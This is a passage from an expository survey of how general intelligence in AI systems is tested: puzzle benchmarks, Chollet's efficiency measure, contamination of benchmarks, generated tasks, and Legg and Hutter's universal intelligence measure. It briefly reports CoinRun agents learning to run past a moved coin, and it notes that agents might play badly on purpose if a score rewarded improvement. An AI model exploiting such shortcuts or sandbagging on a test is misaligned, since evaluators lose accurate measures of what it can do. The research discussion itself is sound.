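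Shojaee and colleagues had considered a version of this objection. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so they ran one model, DeepSeek-R1, with the randomness switched off. It still failed at 8 disks, and it did slightly better with the randomness on. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can also miscalculate a move without random sampling. They also observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12, which is harder to explain. Random slips would easily make single attempts vary that much, though averages over many attempts should vary less.

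In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The output limit no longer mattered, but the model still had trouble at around 8 disks. The researchers took this as partial evidence of a limit on its reasoning. Accumulating errors would produce the same result, because dividing the puzzle into parts did not reduce the number of moves, and one wrong move still made the whole attempt fail.

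Catching the errors makes a large difference. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a program asks a language model for one step at a time, discards suspect answers, and repeats the question until one answer is k votes ahead of any other. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong move. With a lead of k = 4, the wrong move then wins about once in 96 million steps (99⁴). The method completed the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Voting cannot correct a mistake that a model makes every time, so this success suggests that most of the errors were occasional slips. But the researchers had divided the task into single steps themselves, so the result is not evidence that the model could have organized the work.

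Critics also disputed whether the models had really failed another of the four puzzles, River Crossing. Actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues had included versions with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Lawsen pointed out that these versions have no solution, so every model scored zero on them whatever it did. The revised paper keeps only the versions with fewer than six pairs and stresses that most models already failed with three pairs, a version that takes 11 crossings to solve.

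Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the puzzle. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs, and it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four makes search unnecessary. Two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone across in 197 trips. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, versions that very few sequences of crossings solve.

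River Crossing therefore shows a real weakness in some 2025 models, but the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. Newer models can also carry out far longer plans, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the large block problems.

Even if the models had failed for the reasons Shojaee and colleagues gave, the ability they lacked may not be part of general intelligence. Few people could dictate the 1,023 moves for a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi without making a mistake or looking at the pegs, and the Apple experiments had no human comparison group. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging other minds against an inflated idea of what people can do. Shojaee and colleagues defended their ban on outside tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. But those students usually have paper and can check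 their work, and people don't conclude from one slip in a long calculation that a student cannot reason.

### Requirements for every general system

In these disputes, researchers started with a task and argued about the ability behind it. Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, instead starts with twelve proposed requirements for human-level general intelligence. A test set called AGITB has one test for each requirement. Šprogar does not consider the requirements sufficient for general intelligence, so the tests are meant only to show when a system lacks it.

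The system receives a stream of ten-bit signals with no given meaning and has to predict the next one. In the test of generalization, it sees patterns that move one position to the right at each step. It then receives a new pattern, 0001001000, and should predict 0000100100. Other requirements concern noisy signals, changes of rhythm, and response time.

A system has to pass all twelve tests. Nine of them use random inputs and are each repeated 5,000 times, and the system has to succeed every time. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a less than 1% chance of passing one such test (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). A person would very probably fail.

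Contrary to what Šprogar writes, a non-intelligent system that met all the requirements would not refute the hypothesis. It would show only that the requirements are not sufficient, which Šprogar already accepts. Shopping trolleys have wheels but are not cars, and this is no evidence that a car can do without wheels. Only a generally intelligent system that lacked one of the twelve properties could show that the property is unnecessary.

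Šprogar notes that researchers cannot directly check whether people meet the requirements, because they cannot inspect or compare states of the cortex. The argument that general intelligence needs these requirements relies mainly on analogies with the brain, some of which are weak. For example, one requirement is that a system must be unable to learn a repeating sequence in which the same signal is on twice in a row, because a neuron cannot fire again immediately. A system that learned to predict that a lamp would stay on for two steps would therefore fail, even if it could learn everything else. It is hard to see why being able to learn more should rule out general intelligence.

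Another requirement is that every input leaves a permanent trace, though Šprogar acknowledges that no system with fixed memory can strictly achieve this. The system must also start without knowledge of its environment. Language models violate this requirement because of their earlier training, but so do adult humans, and starting with some knowledge does not make a system less general.

The requirement to generalize is much more plausible. Failing its test is still weak evidence that a system cannot generalize, because the test uses only one rule, that a pattern moves to the right. Šprogar notes that a system that generalizes other kinds of rule but ignores the arrangement of the signals would fail. Passing is easier to discount. Šprogar built a learner from ordinary components and tuned it to the tests, and it passed all twelve, but he does not consider it intelligent.

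### Tasks chosen because machines fail them

AGITB's tests came from ideas about the brain. A more common approach is to look for tasks that people find easy and current machines cannot do. Davis (2015) argued for this as an alternative to school exams in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*. Exams contain much that is hard for people and trivial for computers, such as definitions of technical terms, and leave out what everyone knows. Davis suggested asking, for example, whether one can fold a watermelon, or whether the horses of a farmer who died more than 200 years ago are still alive.

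The questions are easy for people, so a machine's failure cannot be blamed on an unreasonable standard. The questions also expose gaps that exams would miss, which helps anyone trying to close them. Davis expected programs of the time to solve only a few easily, but would not have been very surprised if programs could answer questions like the one about the horses within ten years. Today's language models answer such questions easily.

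Greg Kamradt, the president of the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, said in an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that we will have AGI when we can no longer find problems that people can solve and AI cannot. By this definition, one remaining problem is enough to show that we do not have AGI yet. Kamradt claims only that the first set of puzzles measures learning within a narrow domain, not that it measures AGI.

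By referring to puzzles that "people can solve", the definition compares a single machine with everything that people can do between them. When the foundation tested 400 people on its second set of puzzles, the average score was 66%, but the combined answers of five to ten people included a correct one for every puzzle. If failing a puzzle that other people can solve were enough to rule out general intelligence, the average participant would not have it either.

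A low score on tasks chosen in this way also does not measure how far a machine is from the goal. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks that people find easy, and the best machine solves 950. It will score 0% on a test built from the other 50. If the next machine solves the same 950 and 25 of the remaining 50, it will score 50% on that test, although the overall success rate has risen only from 95% to 97.5%.

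The score can even rise without any improvement in the machine. Suppose the machine never solves 40 of the tasks and solves another 20 half the time. One run will produce about 50 failures, about 10 of them from the second group. If the tester turns these 50 tasks into a new test and runs it on the same machine, the machine will solve about 5 of them and score about 10%.

On a test of 50 tasks drawn at random from all 1,000, the two machines would score about 95% and 97.5%. This test would be a better measure of how much they can do, but they would fail so few tasks that it would be much less useful for finding their remaining weaknesses.

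## Keeping the task new to the system and its designers

A test made of tasks that machines fail does not stay useful for long. Developers study the failures, and the next system may pass only because someone has worked out what those tasks require. A general system has to cope with tasks that nobody prepared it for, so a test of generality needs tasks that are new to both the system and the people who built it.

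In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) gives an early example of what goes wrong when a system's designer already knows the task. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Evans knew what the puzzles were like, worked out how to solve them and wrote the method into the program. Even on a puzzle it had never seen, the program would still have been using Evans's method. Chollet therefore distinguishes system-centric generalization, which is handling situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, which is handling situations new to both the system and its developers.

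Keeping a task secret from developers works only for a while. Xu and Ren (2022), in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, call this problem the trap of developers' experience. After a test, developers need to see what went wrong, or the test does little to advance research. But once they have debugged the system on a problem, their own experience has helped to solve it.

Suppose a household robot fails to open a drawer with an unusual latch. After watching the recording, an engineer either adds a routine for that latch or improves the way the robot explores any unfamiliar mechanism. Either change lets the robot open the drawer, so evaluators can't distinguish them by repeating the test, though they can by trying a different latch.

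### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet argues that developers can give a system skill at a known task by building in prior knowledge, as Evans did, or by supplying more training data. For example, a program could store a huge number of situations from a video game, each with the right action, and respond to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but it would be useless at the next game until someone stored situations and actions for that one too.

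Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, the measure is

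intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × GD / (P + E)].

The value is how much we care about the task, and the skill is the level we require. The other three terms compare amounts of information. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well enough is 1,000 bits long.

- P, the priors, is the share of this program that the system supplies before any practice. If someone who had the untrained system would need only another 800 bits to write the program, P is 0.2.
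- E, the experience, is the relevant information that the system receives in practice, as a share of the 1,000 bits. Information counts only if the system has not already absorbed it.
- GD, the generalization difficulty, is the share that would still be missing if one had both the untrained system and the shortest program that does best on the practice material.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with a system that is given two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The system must then label −0.1, and the right answer is "true". The shortest rule that fits the practice points, "true if above zero", gets this wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. If the right answer had been "false", the short rule would have been enough and the task would have had no generalization difficulty.

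Suppose systems A and B both start with 200 of the 1,000 bits, and each practice session contains the same 300 further bits. A learns all 300 in one session. B learns only 100 per session, so it needs three. Its sessions contain 300, 200 and then 100 bits that are new to it, so its experience totals 600 bits. Both systems reach the same skill. The practice material leaves 500 bits unexplained, so GD is 0.5 for both. The table adds C, whose developer wrote the whole solution into it, and sets value and skill to 1.

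| System | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Difficulty (GD) | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three would get the same mark on a test that measured only final skill. C gets zero because it starts with the answer, so nothing in the task is new to it. The lookup table from the video game would also score close to zero, since its practice material covers almost everything in the test.

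The full formula also accounts for how often practice succeeds. If only half of the likely courses of practice bring a system to the required skill, its score is halved.

### What the measure leaves out

Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system. All three information terms depend on the length of a shortest program, which no general procedure can find because some shorter candidates may run forever without giving an answer. Chollet calls it impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks and at a fixed level of skill.

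Bieger and colleagues suggest a practical measure, the training time a system needs to reach a given score, but it is only a rough substitute for E. In the example above, B needs three times as many sessions as A but has only twice the experience, because the formula does not count what B had already absorbed.

The definition is also open to dispute. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it. Chollet makes no stronger claim, writing that many definitions may be valid and that one could also count computation, time, energy or risk.

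The choice of definition can change which system ranks higher. A program that learned a board game from ten matches but took a month over each move could score very well on Chollet's formula. Xu and Ren prefer the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, which includes working in real time. The same program would do badly by that definition.

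### Held-out tasks

The simplest way to keep tasks new is to hide them until the test, as the Animal-AI competition did and as ARC-AGI does with some of its puzzles. Hidden tasks become less useful with use, even if developers see only their scores.

Suppose a team has 20 versions of a system, each of which would solve 60% of such tasks in the long run, and submits them all to the same hidden test of 100 tasks. Chance alone will give the scores a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the best version will typically score about 69%. On 100 new tasks, it would fall back to about 60%. This assumes that the versions make independent mistakes; the gain would be smaller if they made similar ones. But a team that keeps the best version, makes 20 variants of it and submits again can keep gaining points on the test without seeing any of its tasks.

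Test items also get into training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish what they train it on. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had tried to filter out duplicates and had reported a ZebraLogic score. The team has since corrected the error. Most companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders could not find such a mistake in theirs.

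Contamination raises a score by an amount that depends on the rest of the training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes small language models whose training text included varying numbers of copies of the MATH benchmark's test set. More copies gave higher scores because the models memorized test material, not because they got better at mathematics. Further training on fresh text reduced the effect. Finding a test item in the training data is therefore a reason to distrust a score, but it isn't enough to work out what the score would have been without contamination.

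*BeyondBench* (2025) calculates that web-scale training data almost certainly contains at least one item from any given public test. One leaked item in 1,000 adds at most 0.1 percentage points to a score, so the danger comes from leaks as large as ZebraLogic's. BeyondBench avoids both kinds of leak by generating its problems with an algorithm and checking the answers automatically.

### Generated tasks

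A generator can produce new items for every test, which makes memorizing old ones pointless. Researchers first studied this closely with video games, because they had usually tested agents on the same levels used for training. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) wrote a game called CoinRun, in which a character must get past obstacles from the far left of a level to a coin at the far right. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another agent on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. All the agents had the same amount of practice.

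The agents did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones when they had trained on fewer than 4,000 levels. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000, and the agent with unlimited levels did best. A better network improved results on new levels at every training set size, so the number of levels needed depends on the network as well as the game.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 16 games, called Procgen. Agents needed up to 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on old ones. In another experiment, the agents played the levels in a fixed order and moved on only after completing each one. Their competence at the first several levels looked like progress, but shuffling the levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

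*Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) says that 1,000 training levels are enough for an agent to do well on new levels in MiniGrid, a collection of simpler grid worlds, because MiniGrid's levels vary less than Procgen's. A MiniGrid agent that does well after 1,000 levels has not necessarily generalized better than a Procgen agent that needed 10,000, since its new levels may be more like the ones it trained on.

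A generator's output can also contain patterns that a system learns instead of the task. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers moved the coin, agents trained on such levels generally ran past it to the end. The agents picked it up somewhat more often than an agent that ignored coins would have, and training on more varied levels reduced the problem. But testing on millions of new levels from the original generator could not have revealed the problem, because running right succeeds on all of them.

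Chollet had objected to CoinRun on similar grounds. New levels of a known game test only what he calls local generalization, and developers who have the level generator can produce as much training data as they like. He suggested testing programs on related games that the developers have not seen, and measuring how much practice a program needs to reach a set level of skill. A program trained on Dota 2, for instance, might have to learn League of Legends.

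The same objection applies to newer problem generators for language models. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 of them, for subjects such as algebra, logic and graph theory, with adjustable difficulty and automatic marking. These generators are meant for training as well as evaluation. A model that solves the problems without practice has shown something quite different from one that has practised on a million of them, even if their scores are equal.

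One way to get more variety is to generate whole games. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) used a language model to invent and code two-player strategy games, trained an opponent for each game by having it play against itself, and measured how often other language models could beat it. These games vary much more than the levels of CoinRun. Still, a language model invents games from the text it was trained on, and the models being tested were trained on much of the same text.

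*AI GameStore* (2026) instead proposes sampling from all the games that people have made or might make, and comparing a machine with a typical human player given the same playing time. So far its developers have built only a small part of this. Equal playing time controls only the experience gained during the test. A person who has played dozens of similar games and a model that has read thousands of strategy guides both start with a lot of prior knowledge, and nobody can say whose is more useful.

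Xu and Ren want to generate worlds with their own laws of nature. The forces between objects might follow an equation with random coefficients, and some larger regularities would change over time. A problem would consist of the world's current state and a goal state. Developers could inspect everything after a test, because what they learned about one world might not apply to the next.

Xu and Ren presented this as a concept and left the implementation for later. Two of their principles are hard to reconcile. Developers should gain no advantage in the artificial world from their experience of the real one, yet an agent that does well in the artificial world should also adapt to the real one. They answer that a similar process produces both kinds of world, so the real world is like one more instance of it. This is an extensibility argument, and it needs evidence from outside the generator.

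### Open-ended tasks

A tester can also leave the task loosely defined, so that developers have no exact target to prepare for. Johnston proposed such a task around 2010 in *The Toy Box Problem (and a Preliminary Solution)*. A robot gets a box of toys it has never seen and time to play with them. It must then predict how the toys will behave in new situations, and how unfamiliar toys of similar shape or material will behave. If someone empties the box onto the floor, the robot has to put the toys back without breaking them or itself.

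Johnston described four settings, from a simulated flat world to the real world, and four grades of toy, from simple objects to electronic devices. Researchers can start with the easiest of the 16 combinations and make either the setting or the toys harder. In every setting the robot sees the toys only through a camera, and no simulator may give it labels such as "ball". This partly answers Rodney Brooks's complaint that researchers do the perceiving for their programs.

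Johnston's description of the toy box problem is informal on purpose, to discourage developers from tuning their systems to it. He accepted that progress on such problems is not strictly measurable. If two laboratories filled their boxes with different toys, their results would not show whose robot was better. If an outsider packed one box for both, the results would be comparable, but the box would then be a held-out test, and developers would learn about its contents as they used it.

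Johnston's own trial shows how much a developer can contribute even to an open-ended task. The program watched balls, bananas and other toys in a simulated flat world and had to predict what they would do next. After one pair of observations, 95% of the pixels in its predicted pictures were right. But the program started with large priors, in Chollet's terms, because Johnston had already given it a physics simulator. It only had to find two numbers for each toy, its mass and its springiness.

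The 95% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how large the toys were. If a toy covers 2.5% of a plain picture, a prediction that puts it in entirely the wrong place still gets 95% of the pixels right.

### What "new" can mean for a language model

An experimenter who trains an agent on 500 levels knows exactly which levels are new to it. For a model trained on much of the internet, "new" could mean a new wording, a new underlying problem, or a new type of problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. When both are given a new question of that type, the first may have to reason its way to an answer, while the second may only have to continue a familiar pattern.

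Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often training data contains test problems in other words. They call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. They searched all of Olmo 3's later training data and 1% of the text from its initial training, and found semantic duplicates for every item in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, because such filters look for matching strings of text.

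Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test in story form. The model's score rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the half that had no rewritten versions in the training data. Holding back some items of a benchmark therefore does not protect it if the model has been trained on other items of the same type.

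The gain on the untouched half was smaller, about 10 to 11 points, when they mixed the rewritten problems into ordinary training data at four per test item in every 10,000 examples. They had estimated that rate from MBPP because Olmo 3's data contained no duplicates of MuSR. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the model without duplicates got worse during training.

It is less clear whether the extra skill carries over to other tests. The MuSR training did not improve Olmo 3's score on TrueDetective, a related set of mystery stories. But the model scored 28% there, and guessing would give about 24%, so the stories may have been too hard to show a gain. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised the score on another programming test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%.

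Developers may reply that a model which has practised every common type of task is useful however it acquired the skill. Spiesberger and colleagues agree, and they do not claim that progress on benchmarks is illusory. But a rising score on a familiar type of task cannot show whether training has covered more types or the model has become better at handling types that nobody covered. The researchers recommend reporting each benchmark alongside a second test from the same field on which the model already scores well above chance, to see whether a gain on the benchmark appears there too.

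## Scoring a system over many simple environments

A task generator keeps a test new, but someone still has to decide which kinds of task it should produce. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter try to avoid that decision by including every environment a computer can simulate. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express this as a sum over all environments μ in a set E:

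Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, the system under test, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The rewards define the goal.
- E contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.

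Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The table compares three environments.

| Complexity | Weight | Share of the three weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 88.6% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.3% |

An agent that earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two scores 0.25. An agent that does the reverse scores about 0.032, roughly an eighth as much.

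There are more complex environments than simple ones, which increases their combined weight. Eight environments of complexity 5 would together weigh as much as one of complexity 2. But all the weights together cannot exceed 1, so beyond some level of complexity, the infinitely many remaining environments add almost nothing to the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticizes the measure as biased because environments of complexity 100 or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex.

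The environments must be weighted unequally, because infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. With these weights, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. The weights describe a collection of worlds in which simple explanations are usually right, but they don't show whether our own world is like that.

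The measure deals well with the problem that chess posed for earlier tests. Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is a fairly complex environment and the machine could do nothing in the others. A crude learner that records which rewards followed each action, and usually repeats the most rewarding action, would beat it. But unlike Chollet's measure, the formula does not penalize built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large table of prepared responses could score very high, because they care only about how well an agent performs.

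### Approximating the score

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because the sum covers infinitely many environments, each of which may go on forever. K cannot be computed either, because, like the information terms in Chollet's formula, it depends on the length of a shortest program.

One remedy is to replace K with Levin's complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Suppose two programs produce the same output. One is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, so its value is 20 + 10 = 30. The other is 25 bits long and takes 8 steps, so its value is 25 + 3 = 28. The output's complexity is therefore at most 28. To check whether it is lower, a researcher only has to run programs shorter than 28 bits, each for a limited time. A 20-bit program, for example, would have to finish in fewer than 2⁸ = 256 steps to have a value below 28. The search always ends,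 though it may take a very long time.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoid calculating complexity. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), generates programs at random, runs each one as an environment and averages the agent's rewards. If each bit of a program is picked by a coin toss, a particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up, and a particular 11-bit program has a 1 in 2,048 chance. Short programs therefore appear more often in the sample, in the proportion the measure requires, so the average needs no further weighting.

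The programs are in BF, a tiny language with eight instructions, to which Legg and Veness added one for random events. They discarded programs that exceeded 1,000 steps in one round of interaction. They ran each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero. Almost 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer. Programs with fewer than five symbols made dull environments, and the researchers could not understand many of those with 30.

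"An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure" reports tests of several learning programs, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. With 100,000 rounds per environment, the scores followed the expected order, from an agent that only tracks the average reward of each action up to MC-AIXI, which builds a model of its environment and plans with it. MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials, so the scores depend partly on trial length. The agreement with expectations is modest evidence for the test, since MC-AIXI approximates AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter that gets the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure itself.

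Random sampling wastes much of the testing time. As Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, an environment of complexity 1 would come up half the time. Many simple environments also give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they cannot distinguish a good agent from a bad one. It is also not obvious that an agent that solves every environment up to 20 bits of complexity and none beyond is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well in all of them.

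José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test in 2010 that addresses these problems. It admits only environments in which the agent's actions can still affect its rewards at every point. Rewards range from −1 to 1 and balance out, so random behaviour again earns zero on average. They call it an anytime test because an examiner can stop it at any moment and have an estimate, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. The test also adjusts the complexity of the environments to the agent's level. This makes better use of the time, but it replaces Legg and Hutter's weights, so the result no longer estimates their weighted sum.

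### People against a simple learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of this test, without the adjustment, to a learning program and to 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how good each action seems in each situation and updates it after every step.

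Each test had seven exercises, each with three to nine cells linked at random. Two figures, Good and Evil, moved between the cells by repeating fixed sequences of actions. Good left rewards where it went and Evil left penalties, and the player tried to collect the rewards. Players could see all the cells, but neutral symbols stood for the two figures, so people had to work out which was which. Players had 20 steps in the smallest exercise and 80 in the largest, with 350 across the whole test. The researchers generated 20 such tests and gave each one to a person and to the program.

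The program's average reward was 0.259 and the people's was 0.237, with no significant difference (p = 0.51). The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 0.05 in favour of people to 0.09 in favour of the program. This cannot show that the two are equal, but it makes a large human advantage on this test unlikely. Both did worse on exercises with more complex movement patterns, so the complexity measure captured something that affects the performance of both.

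Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough, not that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university lecturer. The result has several possible explanations.

The program and the people were prepared differently. The researchers chose the program's two settings by trying 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions each, in episodes of 10,000 steps. This amounts to at least four billion steps of practice on similar worlds, although it determined only those two numbers. People had only the instructions, but they could remember earlier exercises, while the program started each one afresh.

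The exercises may also have been too short for anyone to show much ability. With nine cells, the player, Good and Evil can be arranged in up to 9³ = 729 ways, but a player had only 80 steps. The researchers point out that longer exercises might help Q-learning more than people, because Q-learning needs many steps to learn.

They consider the choice of environments the most fundamental explanation. Good and Evil followed their sequences whatever the player did, so the player had nobody to outwit or cooperate with, and knowledge from one exercise was of little use in the next. Legg and Veness similarly suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. If this is right, adding figures that react to the player should produce a gap between people and the program. If the cause was preparation, the program should do worse with untuned settings. The 2011 experiment did not vary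 the figures' behavior or the program's settings.

A test can rank people sensibly and still fail in this way. Hernández-Orallo had earlier built the C-test from letter series of known complexity. For example, "a, d, g, j" continues with m and has complexity 9, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" continues with g and has complexity 12. People's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores. But in 2003 Pritika Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could do well on IQ tests, which often use the same kind of question.

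### The choice of reference machine

K depends on the reference machine, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter considered this a minor problem because any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program. Switching machines therefore adds at most a constant number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines.

A small constant matters little for an object whose description takes a million bits, but most of the weight in Υ goes to the simplest environments, whose descriptions are short. A 10-bit change in description length multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

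Suppose an environment gives a total reward of 1 to an agent that always presses "left", and gives nothing more once the agent has pressed "right". We can build a reference machine on which the single digit 1 is a complete program for this environment. Every program for the old machine still works on the new one if we write ten zeros in front of it, so the new machine can describe everything the old one could with at most ten extra bits. The left-only environment then has a weight of 0.5, and all the others together weigh at most 0.001. As a result, an agent that always presses "left" scores at least 0.5, while an excellent learner whose first move happens to be "right" scores at most 0.001.

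Leike and Hutter (2015) prove a general result of this kind in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any behaviour that a computer can carry out, some choice of machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and some choice puts AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the favoured behaviour, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to create, is entirely subjective.

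The result shows that bad machines exist, which Legg and Veness had already accepted. They replied that a simple, natural machine should give sensible results. BF was the first and only language they tried, and the agents ranked in roughly the same order when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or the layout of the tape. This is somewhat reassuring, but all the machines were minor variants of BF, and Legg and Veness called their evidence a single data point.

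Another reply is to let agents practise on sample environments before the test. A good learner would then discover that pressing "left" is nearly always rewarded on the machine described above, and would score well. But the test would still mostly measure whether an agent presses "left".

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that the score's dependence on the choice of machine could be an advantage, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for instance, one could choose a machine on which chess-like environments have short programs. But Deep Blue might well get the highest score on such a machine, so accepting this reply means giving up the idea that one score measures generality.

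The same work proposes restricting the machine so that every environment weighs as much as its mirror image, in which rewards become penalties and penalties become rewards. An agent that ignores its rewards then scores exactly zero, because it loses in the mirror image whatever it gains in the original. This rules out the left-only trick, but a designer could still favour a particular way of responding to rewards. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats symmetry as a candidate desirable property of reference machines and notes that such properties are hard to find.

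*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight. This makes the score easy to calculate, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, a decision Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

### Sampling from games

If researchers have to choose, they can at least choose environments that people find meaningful. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) propose a test that samples from games. Games have clear scores, most let a beginner make some progress, and together they require a wide range of skills, such as planning, navigation, memory and predicting an opponent.

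In one proposal, a computer generates games in a language designed for describing them. A game's complexity is the length of its description plus the logarithm of its running time, and simpler games are generated more often. If a game has a computer opponent, the opponent's program counts towards the complexity.

Each agent gets a fixed amount of time per game, which it divides between practice and evaluation. Only evaluation counts towards the score, and once it starts, the agent cannot return to practice. The agent can therefore explore during practice without being penalized, as it would be if every attempt counted. It also has no reason to play badly on purpose at first, as it might if the score rewarded improvement. Agents that need no practice can start the evaluation at once.

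Most randomly generated games are likely to be trivial or impossible. Schaul and colleagues argue that such games do not affect the ranking of agents, since all reasonable agents win the trivial ones and lose the impossible ones. But they do make the ranking less precise. If 950 of 1,000 games are useless, the ranking depends on the other 50. If an agent would win half of such games in the long run, its win rate on those 50 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between agents could easily be due to chance.

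The reference-machine problem also returns in a milder form. Noughts and crosses takes two pages to describe in the language of Stanford University's General Game Playing competition, but only six lines in Ludi, a language specialized for board games. The choice of language therefore affects how often each game comes up. A poor choice of game language is easier to notice, though, than a poor choice of abstract machine.

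Competitions have put part of the idea into practice. In the Stanford competition, programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before playing it. Schaul and colleagues think this favours reasoning over learning, because the rules leave little to discover. The General Video Game AI competition similarly tests programs on unfamiliar video games. In *FraMoTEC*, Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues object that both competitions cover a fairly narrow range, that people have to build each game carefully by hand, and that contests between programs make it hard to measure progress from year to year. A program can win more often because it has improved or because its opponents are weaker.

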